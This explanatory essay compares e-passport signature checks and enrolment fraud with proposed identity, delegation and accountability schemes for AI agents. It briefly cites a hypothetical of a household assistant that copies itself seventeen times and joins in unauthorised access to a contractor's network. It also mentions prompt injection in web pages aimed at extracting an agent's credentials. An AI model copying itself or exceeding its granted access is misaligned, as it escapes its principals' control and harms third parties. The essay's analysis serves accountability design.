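# What electronic passports teach about identity and accountability for AI agents

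## Electronic passports and AI agents: the background

An electronic passport is a passport booklet with a computer chip in it. The issuing state writes the holder's details and photograph to the chip and adds a digital signature, which only that state can produce but anyone with the right public key can check. A border officer can use the signature to judge whether the details are genuine without relying on paper and ink. More than a billion of these passports are in circulation, and states have been issuing and checking them for about twenty years. Several companies and researchers now offer the same technique as a way for a website, a bank or a public office to tell what an AI agent is, whom it acts for and who answers for what it does. Some call the result an "agent passport".

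### What the chip was for

Passport inspectors look for three kinds of fraud, defined in *Border Security* (2010), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Counterfeiting is the unauthorised making of a document. Forgery is the fraudulent alteration of a genuine one. The third kind is an impostor's use of a genuine document that belongs to somebody else. Before passports had chips, the defences were physical. Genuine passports have detailed designs in particular fonts and colours, and an officer who knew them might notice that a false one looked or felt wrong.

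The chip gave the officer a second copy of the data to compare with the printed page. On a US passport, it stores the holder's name, date and place of birth, gender, nationality, document number, expiry date and facial image, along with the security data needed to check the signature. This check, called passive authentication, is meant to detect counterfeits and alterations. It cannot by itself detect an impostor using a genuine passport. To detect impostors, an officer or automated gate compares the stored photograph with the traveller's face.

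In a short history of electronic passports, Kefauver dates the international work on them to 1992, when the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United nations agency for air travel, set up a working group on new technologies. Malaysia was the first country to issue passports with chips, in 1998. According to the trade publication SecurityInfoWatch, it had issued 5.5 million of them while it was still planning a version that met the ICAO standard. Belgium began issuing ICAO-standard passports in 2004, and the United States followed in 2005. The standard specifies how the chip stores data and how a reader accesses it, so that equipment in one country can read a passport from another.

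Electronic passports then spread quickly. SecureIDNews' *E-passports spread to half the globe* gives ICAO's estimate for July 2011 as 93 states and more than 345 million documents. The Biometrics Institute's *20-year Anniversary Report* puts the figures for 2020 at 145 countries and roughly a billion documents. More recent sources give similar figures. ICAO's *ePassport Basics* reports over a billion passports and more than 140 issuers, including a few non-state bodies such as the United Nations. *Ukrainian forensic experts certified in biometric chip authentication for stronger border security*, from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), gave much the same numbers in 2025. The billion figure is probably better treated as a minimum than as a count.

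### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A *hash* is a short, fixed-length value that a public algorithm computes from data of any length. The same data always give the same hash, and changed data give a different one. A *digital signature* combines a hash with a pair of matching keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The signer uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the data.

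An example with very small numbers shows how this works. Suppose Bob sends Alice the message PAY 50. He computes a toy hash by replacing each letter with its place in the alphabet, adding those numbers and the digits in the message, and taking the remainder after dividing by 33. P, A and Y become 16, 1 and 25, and adding 5 and 0 brings the total to 47, which leaves a remainder of 14. Bob's private key is 7, so he raises 14 to the seventh power, divides by 33 again, and gets a remainder of 20. He sends this number with the message as his signature. Alice knows that Bob's public key is 3, so she raises 20 to the third power, which is 8,000, and divides by 33 to get a remainder of 14. She then hashes the message she received, also gets 14, and accepts the message.

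Now suppose somebody changes the message to PAY 90 on its way to Alice. She hashes the message she receives and gets 18, but the signature still yields 14. The numbers don't match, so she rejects the message. She can do this without knowing the original message or asking Bob.

This example uses the arithmetic of RSA, one of the older signature schemes, but it is insecure for two reasons. PAY 41 also hashes to 14, so Bob's signature would be valid for that message too. With a number as small as 33, anyone can work out the private key from the public one. Real systems use hash functions and keys that make it infeasible to find a second message with the same hash or to calculate the private key from the public one.

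The check still depends on two assumptions, which GAO states in its account of Bob and Alice. Bob alone must control his private key, and Alice must be sure that the public key she uses is his. Bob has to guard his private key. Alice's problem is harder because she may never have met Bob, and *certificates* address it. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certification authority, that a given public key belongs to a given party. If Alice already has the authority's public key, she can check the certificate the same way she checked the message.

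The authority's own key may come with a certificate from a higher authority, and so on upwards. This *chain of certificates* must end in a key that the verifier accepts without further proof, called the *trust anchor*. *Public key infrastructure* (PKI) is the system of authorities, certificates, rules and lists that lets a verifier decide which public keys to trust.

The certificate chain for passports is short. Each issuing state has one country signing certification authority (CSCA) at the top, which certifies a larger number of document signers, whose keys sign individual passports. A border system reads the signature from the chip, checks it against the document signer's certificate, and checks that certificate against the issuing state's CSCA certificate. The document signer's certificate is usually stored on the chip. The border authority has to get the CSCA certificate separately,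 in advance and from a source it trusts, because without it the check shows only that the data were signed with somebody's key.

### Four words that are easy to confuse

People discussing identity often confuse four ideas. *Identification* concerns who or what a party is. *Authentication* tests whether a claim, including a claim about identity, is true. *Authorisation* determines what the party may do, and *accountability* determines who answers for what was done.

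At a border, identification, authentication and the decision to admit someone happen in quick succession. A traveller hands over a passport whose name, nationality and number identify one person. The officer authenticates the traveller by checking the document and comparing the photograph with the traveller's face. Whether to let the traveller in is a separate decision. According to GAO, US officers must determine admissibility as well as confirm identity. Someone with a flawless passport and a matching face can still be refused entry. If the traveller gets in and later breaks the law, a reliable record of who entered helps the police find the right person, but the passport doesn't establish whether that person is guilty or who must pay for the damage.

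The four are easier to separate online. After a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet's main standards body, the digital identity consultant Heather Flanagan argued in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that knowing which software is making a request is of very little help in deciding whether to grant it. A service can also establish that an agent has authority for a particular action without learning who granted that authority. Similarly, an usher can show someone with a theatre ticket to a seat without knowing their name.

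The difference matters for privacy. Flanagan gives the example of an agent told to find a flight that suits its user's medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets the user to a job interview without their current employer finding out. The airline needs only some of this information. Identifying the person behind an agent whenever there is doubt about the agent would make such details easier to link across services.

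### What an AI agent does, and why services ask about it

An *AI agent* is a system built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending requests or buying goods, with little step-by-step human direction. A person gives it a job in ordinary language and it works out the steps. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, describes jobs such as finding a better energy tariff, challenging a parking fine, cancelling a subscription and putting together a benefits application. The agent may contact several organisations, gather evidence, write emails, pass part of the work to other agents, and come back to the person when it needs a decision. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its *principal*, and the party that runs it and holds its keys is its *operator*. When a customer books a hotel through a company's agent, the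 customer is the principal and the company is usually the operator.

How much of this already happens is less clear than the forecasts suggest. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar cites an estimate of $3 trillion to $5 trillion in agent-led commerce by 2030. He heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards that has an interest in the standards he calls for. Loosemore, more cautiously, reports that visits to US shops from generative-AI services grew 4,700% in the year to July 2025, but from a tiny base, and that most were people doing research, not agents buying things.

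Flanagan distinguishes several reasons a service might want to know what it is dealing with. One is liability, because somebody has to bear the loss if an agent exceeds its budget or buys something its user told it not to buy. Another is security, since a service must tell legitimate requests from malicious ones. A service that knows it is dealing with software can also supply information in a form that suits software. Some businesses also have a commercial concern that customers who use agents won't see advertisements or offers to upgrade. These purposes require different information, and some may not require the service to identify the agent.

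To a bank or merchant, a purchase that a customer ordered and one made by a compromised agent can look the same. The service may not know that an agent is involved. Some agents run on their operator's servers and sign their requests, but others, as Loosemore explains, work inside the user's browser or phone. The service then receives the same cookies, account identity and device signals that the person would have sent. A credential helps only with the agents that present one. This is a large difference from a border, where everybody has to present a document.

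Records inside organisations are often no better. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, secret strings that give a program access to a service. If five agents use one key, nobody can tell from the key which of them acted. Organisations also have no shared way to prove to each other who owns an agent or who answers for it, according to *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026). Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocol, has joined the advisory council of a group that wants to tie each agent's identity to a domain name.

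### Why "passport"

The word "passport" is attractive because passports are a familiar example of a credential that strangers accept across borders, under a common standard, trusting the issuer without having to contact it. DigiCert's *AI Agent Trust Overview*, a certificate company's product page, makes the comparison explicitly and extends it to visas and stamps. Trulioo's *Know Your Agent (KYA)*, a white paper written with the payments firm PayOS, introduces a "Digital Agent Passport" for online shopping. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, asked for "birth certificates" instead, according to the web address of PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

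These products and proposals use "passport" somewhat differently from border officers. In *Before the Tool Call* (2026), a design for checking an agent's actions before it takes them, an agent passport is a signed credential that binds the agent's identity to the actions it may perform. The paper's sample permits fetching web pages, reading files and charging payments, with limits on the amounts. A traveller's passport identifies the holder but does not list permitted actions, and the country of arrival decides whether to admit them, through a visa or at the border. An agent passport of this kind is closer to a combined passport and visa, often from a single issuer, whereas a traveller's passport and visa normally come from different states with different interests.

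The comparison is weakest where passports depend on facts about people. A passport photograph ties the document to the traveller's body. An agent has no body, and its operator can change the instructions and tools that shape its behaviour between tasks. The operator can also run several copies of an agent at the same time, each with an equal claim to the credential, whereas a traveller can only be in one place. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection and calls in other companies' agents to help. Three months later, investigators arrive about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network, and some of the agents involved no longer exist. Finally, a state usually knows its citizens from civil records, can prosecute them and generally has to take them back when another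 country expels them. No state has this relationship with an agent, which has no nationality or legal personality, so a person or an organisation has to answer for it, and somebody has to establish which one.

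## What checking a passport's signature proves

A valid signature on a passport chip proves that somebody signed the data with a key the issuing state certified, and that the data have not changed since. An inspector needs other evidence to establish whether the data are true and whether they describe the traveller at the desk.

### Judging an object and checking a statement

Officers at the first desk have little time to judge a passport by its paper and printing. According to GAO, an officer in the United States who has doubts can send the traveller to secondary inspection, where another officer examines the documents more closely and makes the final decision.

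An officer working this way can accept a good counterfeit, or suspect a genuine passport because it is worn or comes from a country whose passports the officer rarely sees. A stricter officer tends to let fewer counterfeits through but send more honest travellers to secondary inspection. Two officers may also disagree about the same passport.

A signature check tests the data on a passport's chip rather than the booklet. In the older check, an officer judged whether a booklet looked like a passport from, say, Utopia, the imaginary country on ICAO's specimen passports. Now a computer can check whether a key certified by Utopia signed exactly these data. The result is the same at every desk, and an officer who has never seen a Utopian passport can use it. As long as the hash function and signature scheme are sound, altered data have practically no chance of passing.

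Signature checks can also go wrong. They accept anything the state signed, including a false name. A border authority cannot complete the check without the state's certificate, and a production fault can make a genuine passport fail. A stolen signing key could do much more harm than an officer who misses one counterfeit, because it could make any number of false passports pass at every border that accepts that key.

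ICAO therefore advises against relying on the signature alone. The seventh edition of its governing specification, *Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2015), usually known as Doc 9303, treats the signature as an additional measure for border officers to use alongside inspection of the physical document. Under Doc 9303, a passport with an unusable or unverifiable chip is not necessarily invalid, and the receiving state may rely on the other security features instead.

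### Passive authentication, step by step

Part 10 of Doc 9303 specifies how the chip stores data, Part 11 the security mechanisms, and Part 12 the certificates. The current edition of Part 11 is the eighth, ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2021), and an ICAO advisory group has working papers on a ninth. In the seventh edition, every chip and every inspection system must support passive authentication. Most of the other protections are optional for states.

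The chip stores its contents in numbered *data groups*. Data group 1 repeats the machine-readable zone, the lines of characters at the bottom of the passport's photo page. Data group 2 holds the photograph. Some states add fingerprints in data group 3 or iris images in data group 4. When a state issues a passport, it makes a list containing a hash of each data group and signs the list with a document signer's key. It then stores the list and signature on the chip in a file called the *document security object*.

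On most passports, the reader first has to use information from the printed page to gain access to the chip. This makes it hard to read a passport that the traveller has not handed over. The inspection system can then carry out passive authentication:

1. It reads the document security object, which contains the document signer's certificate.
2. It checks that certificate with the public key of the issuing state's country signing authority. The border authority must already hold this key and have decided to trust it.
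3. It checks revocation lists to see whether the state has withdrawn either certificate.
4. It uses the document signer's public key to check the signature on the list of hashes.
5. It reads the data groups it needs, hashes each one, and compares the results with the list.

The check is called "passive" because the chip only supplies stored data and performs no calculation to prove that it is genuine. Each data group has its own hash, so a reader can check some groups without reading others. A border post can verify the photograph, for example, without access to the fingerprints.

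An inspection system can check a passport's signature without asking the issuing state about the traveller. States exchange certificates and revocation lists, which each border authority can then use to check passports. ICAO says that validation involves no exchange of passport holders' personal data, so a state need not learn from the signature check where its citizens are travelling.

Doc 9303 also recommends checks that involve no cryptography. The country code should match in the document signer's certificate, the country signing certificate, data group 1 and the printed page. The passport's issue date should fall within the period when the document signer was allowed to use its private key. A system that checked only the signatures could miss a passport whose printed country differs from the country that signed its data.

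### What happens if somebody changes the photograph

*e-Passport Validation and Fraud Detection* (Rajeshkumar, 2022) shows by example why passive authentication needs both hashes and a signature. Rajeshkumar edits the part of Doc 9303 that deals with certificates. The numbers below are invented to make his example easier to follow.

Suppose Utopia issues a passport to Anna Maria Eriksson. Her written details hash to 41 and her photograph to 68. (Real hashes are much longer.) The document signer signs the list "41, 68". Somebody later replaces the photograph on the chip with one that hashes to 23. The table shows the result of this change and of two attempts to hide it.

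| What has changed | Does the photograph match the listed hash? | Is the signature on the list valid? | Does the signer's certificate lead to Utopia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes, both are 68 | Yes | Yes |
| The photograph | No, 23 against 68 | Yes | Yes |
| The photograph and its listed hash | Yes, both are 23 | No, Utopia signed "41, 68" | Yes |
| The photograph, its listed hash, the signature and the certificate | Yes, both are 23 | Yes, under the new key | No, Utopia did not certify that key |

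If a forger changes only the photograph, the hash comparison fails. Changing the listed hash to 23, to match the new photograph, fixes the comparison but invalidates the signature, because the document signer signed a different list. Without the document signer's private key, the forger would have to sign the new list with another key. GAO notes that a forger could generate such a key and put a matching certificate on the chip, so the inspection system must check who issued the certificate.

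A failed hash comparison shows the inspector which data group differs from the list. The inspector learns less when the signature check fails, because the cause could be an altered list or a mistake the state made when producing the passport.

### The layers of a full inspection

Rajeshkumar divides a full inspection into four layers. The inspector checks that the signed object is valid, that the data on the chip match it, that the booklet matches the chip, and that the traveller matches the photograph. Passive authentication covers the first two layers. The other two require an officer or a machine to examine the physical booklet and the traveller.

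Somebody could alter a passport's printed page and leave the chip untouched, and the chip would still pass passive authentication. To catch this, the officer compares data group 1 with the machine-readable zone and data group 2 with the printed photograph. ICAO describes any discrepancy between chip and page as a clear sign of tampering. Once the signature is verified, the officer can check the page against a reliable copy on the chip instead of deciding from the printing alone whether the name is original.

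Passive authentication confirms only that a genuine authority issued the data on the chip. ICAO slightly overstates this when it says that authenticating the chip confirms that a genuine authority issued the passport held by the traveller. Comparing the chip's data with the passport's data page connects them to the booklet, and ICAO goes on to recommend doing so.

ICAO advises that inspection systems be able to display at least three results: successful authentication, failed authentication, and no readable chip. A successful result applies only to the electronic part of the passport, so an officer or an automated system still has to compare the chip data with the physical document.

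Sometimes a border authority cannot do passive authentication because it doesn't have the issuing state's certificate. ICAO's *Domestic Policy and Operational Procedures* suggests that it then compare the printed details, the machine-readable zone and the chip data with one another. This can expose a careless alteration to one of them, but it is much weaker than a signature check because a forger could have written the same false details in all three places.

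Finally, the officer or an automated gate compares the traveller's face with the photograph to detect impostors.

A service can check the cryptography of an AI agent's credential in much the same way as a passport's. But an agent has no body, so the service needs another way to connect the credential to the agent presenting it.

### From a valid signature to a person

It is tempting to argue that because a passport's signature is valid, the traveller must be the person named in it. The argument needs four further premises:

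1. Only the issuing state could use the signing key.
2. The state issued the passport to the right person under the right name.
3. The chip is the original and not a copy.
4. The traveller is the person to whom the state issued the passport.

If all four are true, the conclusion follows, but any of them can be false even when the signature is valid.

States can do a lot to protect their signing keys. GAO found that the US State Department generated and stored its keys in hardware that met a federal security standard, and had procedures to limit the risk of disclosure. But Hornek (2026), in *ICAO Doc 9303 & Post Quantum Cryptography (PQC)*, says that compromise of private keys "remains an issue" and that the cryptography is not the cause. A state with an excellent signature scheme can still fail to control who uses the key. ICAO's working groups also regard passive authentication as the passport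 protection most vulnerable to future quantum computers, which could calculate private keys from public ones.

A compromised key would cast doubt on many genuine passports too. ICAO says that withdrawing one document signer's certificate can affect up to 150,000 passports, depending on the issuing state's policy. It also says that states rarely withdraw certificates because of fraud, and that probably only a small fraction of the affected passports would be fraudulent. But an inspector could no longer tell the genuine passports from the fraudulent ones by the signature alone.

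Passive authentication cannot distinguish an original chip from an exact copy, because the copied data have the same hashes and signature. Doc 9303 says that the check does not prevent exact copying or substitution of the chip. Active or chip authentication can detect a copy by testing whether the chip holds a secret key of its own, but both are optional under Doc 9303. A copier still cannot change the name or photograph without invalidating the signature, so an exact copy is mainly useful to the holder or somebody who resembles the holder.

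Someone other than the rightful holder can present a passport with an original chip. The signature stays valid when a passport is stolen, even after the owner reports the theft. Border authorities need other records, such as INTERPOL's database of stolen and lost travel documents, to learn of a report. They also need the face comparison to detect an impostor using a passport that nobody has reported.

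The remaining premise is that the state issued the passport to the right person. This is the hardest one for a border officer to test, because the decision to issue the passport was made in another country, often years earlier.

### Fraud at the application office

During *enrolment*, a passport office has to establish who an applicant is and whether that person is entitled to a passport. If the applicant deceives the office, the state signs false information with its genuine key. The passport is real, so passive authentication should still succeed.

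British investigators call the result a *fraudulently obtained genuine passport*. The UK's National Crime Agency (2023) reported on three men, sentenced that May, who supplied such passports to criminals for up to £20,000 each. The authorities had issued the passports in the normal way, but the applications contained false information. Customers included murderers, a drug trafficker and another fugitive.

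If such a passport had the fugitive's own photograph beside another person's name, it could pass all four layers of inspection at a border. The signature would be valid, the chip would match the page, and the photograph would match the traveller, but the name would be wrong. Better equipment for checking signatures wouldn't help, although a watchlist containing the fugitive's face might.

This helps to explain the price. The CPS, the public prosecution service for England and Wales, says such passports are highly sought after because they appear legitimate. A buyer gets the state's own paper, printing and signature.

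In principle, making passports harder to forge should push some fraud towards the application office. As an invented example, suppose 100 travellers a year use altered passports and 20 use fraudulently obtained ones. Officers judging by eye catch 70 of the altered passports and none of the others, so 50 travellers get through. With signature checks, they catch 99 of the altered passports, and 21 travellers get through.

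In that example, fraudulently obtained passports rise from 40% to about 95% of the cases that get through, even though nobody has changed tactics. A growing share of enrolment fraud therefore does not by itself show that criminals have switched to it. But suppose 30 of the 100 people who would have used altered passports obtain genuine ones by deception instead. About 50 travellers then get through, as before the checks, so checking signatures has produced almost no overall gain. In reality, passport offices would catch some of those 30 people, and the extra cost would deter others.

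The published evidence shows that application fraud exists, but not how much fraud has shifted to it. The British case has no comparable figures from before and after chips were introduced. Such figures would also be hard to interpret, because a passport obtained through application fraud looks like any other and may never be counted as fraudulent.

Reports from Frontex, the European Union's border agency, suggest that forgery persists. *Frontex Annual Risk Analysis 2025/2026* (Riehle, 2025) reports that the agency saw an increase in forged documents at air borders. That category may include documents without chips, so the increase doesn't show that passive authentication is failing. In its next assessment, *Risk Analysis for 2026/2027*, published in June 2026, Frontex expects some criminal networks to respond to Europe's new entry and exit records with fake documents, fraudulently obtained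 ones, or genuine documents carried by impostors, according to the travel news site VisasNews.

Secure Identity Alliance's *Understanding Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) in Passport Management* lists manufactured counterfeits, false applications and stolen blank passports as separate threats. Signature checks help with counterfeits and with blanks stolen before the state added a holder's details, but they don't detect false applications. According to Biometric Update's *Scattershot ID techniques in passports are not catching fraudsters*, an earlier report from the alliance rejected the idea that chips and biometrics would largely end passport fraud, and put more weight on officers' training and equipment. The alliance is an industry body, but its conclusion fits the limits that ICAO describes.

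Protecting enrolment requires different work from protecting a signature. ICAO's *Guide for Assessing Security of Handling and Issuance of Travel Documents* (2016) has chapters on applications, entitlement, storing blank books and adding holders' details. ICAO also publishes a guide on evidence of identity, dated July 2026. ICAO specialists have been reorganising the issuance guide into modules to make it easier to use. A Pacific workshop in August 2025 covered both guides.

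An inspector cannot learn from passive authentication how well a passport office followed this advice, because a careless office can produce signatures as valid as a careful one's. The receiving state has to judge the quality of the issuing state's enrolment in some other way, or accept the risk.

Guidance from UKVI, the British visa and immigration service, distinguishes between whether a document is genuine and whether it was properly issued. When officials accept that an applicant cannot provide a passport, they must be satisfied that the other evidence is genuine, properly issued, not reported lost or stolen, and directly related to the applicant. A fraudulently obtained passport could pass a check that it is genuine but fail a check that it was properly issued.

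The same limit applies to credentials for AI agents. Suppose a company signs a statement that an agent acts for Jane Smith and may spend £200. A shop that checks the signature learns that somebody with the company's key signed the statement and that nobody has changed it since. The shop doesn't learn whether Jane Smith asked for the agent or someone else opened an account in her name. To rely on the credential as evidence that she asked for the agent, the shop needs to know how the company checked her identity and her instructions before signing.

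## What an AI agent's credential can state

A signed statement that an agent acts for Jane Smith and may spend £200 contains several claims, and the company that signs it can vouch for some better than others. The company knows which key it gave the agent, but it may not know who Jane Smith is, and only she can decide what the agent may spend. A passport chip is simpler because one state signs everything on it.

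### Five statements and who can sign them

An agent's credential might carry any of these statements:

| Statement | Who is in a position to know | Who could sign it |
|---|---|---|
| This key signed this request | Anyone with the request and the public key | The holder of the private key |
| This key belongs to this operator | The operator, and anyone who has checked its company records or its control of a web domain | A certificate authority or the domain's owner |
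| The agent acts for this principal | The principal, and a service where the principal has signed in | The principal or that service |
| The agent may do these things until this time | The principal, and whoever controls the account or service concerned | The principal or that service |
| The agent runs this model or software | The operator, and whoever hosts the model or the machine | The operator, the host, or a chip in the machine |

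A seller can check the signature on a request directly. The operator's name is a fact that an outsider can look up, but may get wrong. Permissions are different because the principal makes them true by granting them. If Jane signs a statement that her agent may spend £80, the agent has that permission, provided she has £80 to spend and understood what she was signing. Signing a statement that an agent runs a particular model doesn't make it run that model, and even an accurate statement may become false within an hour.

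The word "agent" is also ambiguous. Otsuka and colleagues, whose survey drew on about 80 papers, standards and industry reports, distinguish the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the running program, and the authority delegated to it. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed an ID for each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, so that people dealing with it could look up its safety certifications or find out whom to contact to shut it down. Their *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) treats identity as one part of a set of shared systems that would also shape agents' interactions and help people detect and remedy harm.

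Most of the schemes that exist come from engineers working on narrower problems, and each carries only some of the five statements.

### Signed web requests

Websites have usually recognised automated visitors by their internet address or by the name the software gives itself. Anyone can copy the name, and it is often unclear which of a cloud company's customers is using an address. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose signatures instead. Their scheme, known as Web Bot Auth, works as follows:

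1. The operator makes a pair of keys and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
2. The agent signs part of each request with the private key. It sends the signature along with a list of what the signature covers, an expiry time and the address of the public key.
3. The receiving site fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy it fetched earlier, and checks the signature.
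4. If the check succeeds, the site can apply its own rules to that address, such as a limit on requests per minute.

The site recognises an operator by its address, not its key, so the operator can replace its keys and still be recognised. The operator vouches for its own key, with no equivalent of a passport system's country signing authority. The site relies on the ordinary web certificate for the operator's domain to know that it has reached the right server.

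A valid signature shows that somebody with a key published at an address such as railhelper.example signed the covered part of the request. Meunier and Major say it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad record can abandon one address and set up another. The scheme is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

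A signature may cover only the site's name and the address of the key. It is then valid for any request to that site until it expires, whether a search for train times or an order for a ticket, and somebody who observed it could reuse it. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Operators can restrict its use further by also signing the type of request, the page and a hash of the contents, but the draft does not require them to.

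The charter on IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page limits the working group to authenticating the agent and puts the end user out of scope. IETF approved the charter in October 2025 and set an April 2026 deadline for submitting a specification. The group has fallen behind, and the first working-group version of Meunier and Major's draft did not come out until 1 September 2026.

The individual draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) would let operators publish a card giving an agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. Sites would have only the operator's word for this information. Another individual draft, Rescorla and Barnes's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), instead proposes that sites sort and limit automated traffic without tying a request to a particular sender. That may be enough for a site that only wants to avoid being overwhelmed.

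### Certificates for running programs

Large organisations run many programs that have to recognise one another. Engineers call a running program a *workload*, and SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely used system for identifying workloads. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI agent as a workload that repeatedly calls a language model and a set of tools until it finishes its task. The six engineers who wrote the paper work at companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta.

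A SPIFFE identifier looks like a web address. In spiffe://railhelper.example/ticket-buyer, "railhelper.example" names a *trust domain*, within which one authority issues credentials, and "ticket-buyer" names the program. Before issuing a credential, the authority gathers evidence about the program, such as which machine it is running on and whether its code matches an approved version. If the evidence satisfies the operator's policy, the authority issues a short-lived certificate. The program renews it automatically, and the authority can check the evidence again each time. When the program connects to another service, both sides can present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys.

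The evidence check corresponds to enrolment at a passport office, but no official takes part and the check can happen many times a day.

Kasselman and colleagues add two rules for agents. Operators should not use a fixed API key as an agent's identity, because anyone who obtains the key can use it. The language model must never have access to the agent's credentials, because somebody could hide instructions in a web page telling the model to reveal them. The surrounding program therefore keeps the credentials where the model can't access them.

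A workload certificate identifies a program within a trust domain. It does not identify Jane, and it contains little information about the model. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that SPIFFE establishes which machine or software container is running but not which model weights. To rely on the certificate, a seller outside the operator's trust domain needs that domain's root keys and a reason to trust them.

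SPIFFE is in production use. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and guidelines and rated only one entry, SPIFFE together with related IETF work, as production-ready. In April 2026 they described the draft by Kasselman and colleagues as an individual submission with unfinished security sections. An IETF working group has since adopted it, and by September Kasselman and colleagues had a successor draft under the group's name. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, not that the text is a standard.

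### Delegated access tokens

People already let one online service act for them on another, usually through a protocol called OAuth. IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026) gives the example of a photo-sharing site whose users can let a printing company fetch their private pictures without giving it their passwords or control of their accounts.

An agent can use the same arrangement. Suppose Jane has an account with a train company. Her agent sends her to the company's sign-in page, where she signs in and approves a request to let the agent buy tickets for up to £100 until Friday. The company then issues an *access token*, which the agent presents when it books. The company both issues and checks this credential, so it doesn't have to trust an outside issuer. But Jane has to repeat this with every company her agent deals with.

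A token can name Jane as the person whose authority it carries and the agent as the party using it. If it names only Jane, the company's records will suggest that she bought the ticket herself. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) addresses this with separate linked tokens for the user, the agent and the delegation between them. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes the proposal as an extension of OAuth and the related sign-in standard OpenID Connect that lets a user give an agent limited authority and withdraw it later, with a clear chain of accountability.

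South also led the writing of an OpenID Foundation white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). Otsuka and colleagues credit the foundation with recognising that an agent should act on a user's behalf and not impersonate the user. They object that its approach relies on asking the user for consent through a separate channel, which cannot keep up with autonomous agents. This objection is strong for an agent that makes hundreds of small requests an hour, but matters much less for somebody using an agent to buy one ticket.

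#### When an agent delegates to another agent

Suppose Jane allows a travel agent program to search for and buy tickets, spending up to £100, until 6 p.m. on Friday. The program passes the purchase to a specialised ticket agent, which it allows to buy tickets for up to £80 until noon, but not to search for them. Most designs follow a rule called *scope attenuation*, under which each grant may narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it.

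To enforce the rule, the seller needs to see the whole chain. It checks that Jane signed or approved the grant to the travel agent and that the travel agent signed the grant to the ticket agent. It then works out what the whole chain permits. If the grants have spending limits L₁ to Lₙ, expiry times T₁ to Tₙ and sets of permitted actions A₁ to Aₙ, the last agent has:

- a spending limit of min(L₁, …, Lₙ), here £80
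- an expiry time of min(T₁, …, Tₙ), here noon
- the actions in A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ, those that every grant allows, here only buying.

If the travel agent had tried to grant £150, the seller could see that Jane allowed only £100, and either refuse the order or apply her limit. A seller that saw only the last grant would allow £150.

The rule limits each agent separately but not all of them together. The travel agent could give two ticket agents £80 each. Both grants are narrower than Jane's, yet the two agents could spend £160 between them, so somebody has to keep a running total.

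The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which runs a worldwide system of company identifiers, discusses this problem in its working paper *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026). The paper separates a mandate's terms, which are fixed at issue, from its state, such as how much of the limit the agent has used or whether the principal has withdrawn the mandate. A card network already checks a customer's available funds at the moment of payment, but on open payment systems no single intermediary tracks an agent's remaining authority. GLEIF lists five candidates to check each transaction, including the buyer's bank, the payment system and the buyer, and expects different uses to need different ones.

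The seller also has to understand what each grant permits. It might not know, for instance, whether permission to "arrange travel" includes buying a non-refundable ticket. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth handles a single delegation well but has no standard way to handle several in a row or to match its permissions to what an agent can do.

The IETF has begun to work on this. Its OAuth group's charter, approved in June 2026, includes authorising automated agents that act for users, even across several organisations. By then the IETF had also approved a specification for carrying identity and authorisation from one organisation's systems to another's. As of May, the group planned to submit a consolidated version of OAuth and a specification for *transaction tokens* in December 2026. These tokens carry the identities of the user and the calling program through a series of requests inside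 one system.

Individual authors have been quicker. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions to record a user's consent and support repeated delegation. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) aims to do this with existing mechanisms and no new token formats. There are now so many of these drafts that many authors were claiming the same name, AIP, according to the OAuth group's June minutes (IETF, 2026).

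### Credentials that the agent carries

*Verifiable credentials* are closer in form to a passport. An issuer signs a set of claims about a person or thing, the holder keeps the credential, and a verifier can check it with the issuer's public key. The issuer could be a bank, an employer or a company that audits models, so a verifiable credential could carry any of the five statements, though how much it proves depends on who signed it.

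Many designs pair these credentials with *decentralised identifiers*. Ramil and colleagues explain that the holder creates such an identifier from a public key, without having to apply to a central registrar. The identifier leads to a document containing the holder's public keys, and the holder proves control of the identifier by signing with the matching private key. By itself, the signature shows only that the holder controls that key. Anyone can create as many identifiers as they like, so the useful information has to come from credentials signed by somebody else.

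Ramil and colleagues argue that a central registrar is a poor fit for agents, because operators can copy and retire agents at machine speed on platforms that don't trust one another. SPIFFE is a partial counterexample, since it already lets a central authority within one organisation issue identities automatically to short-lived programs. The argument is stronger when agents work across organisations.

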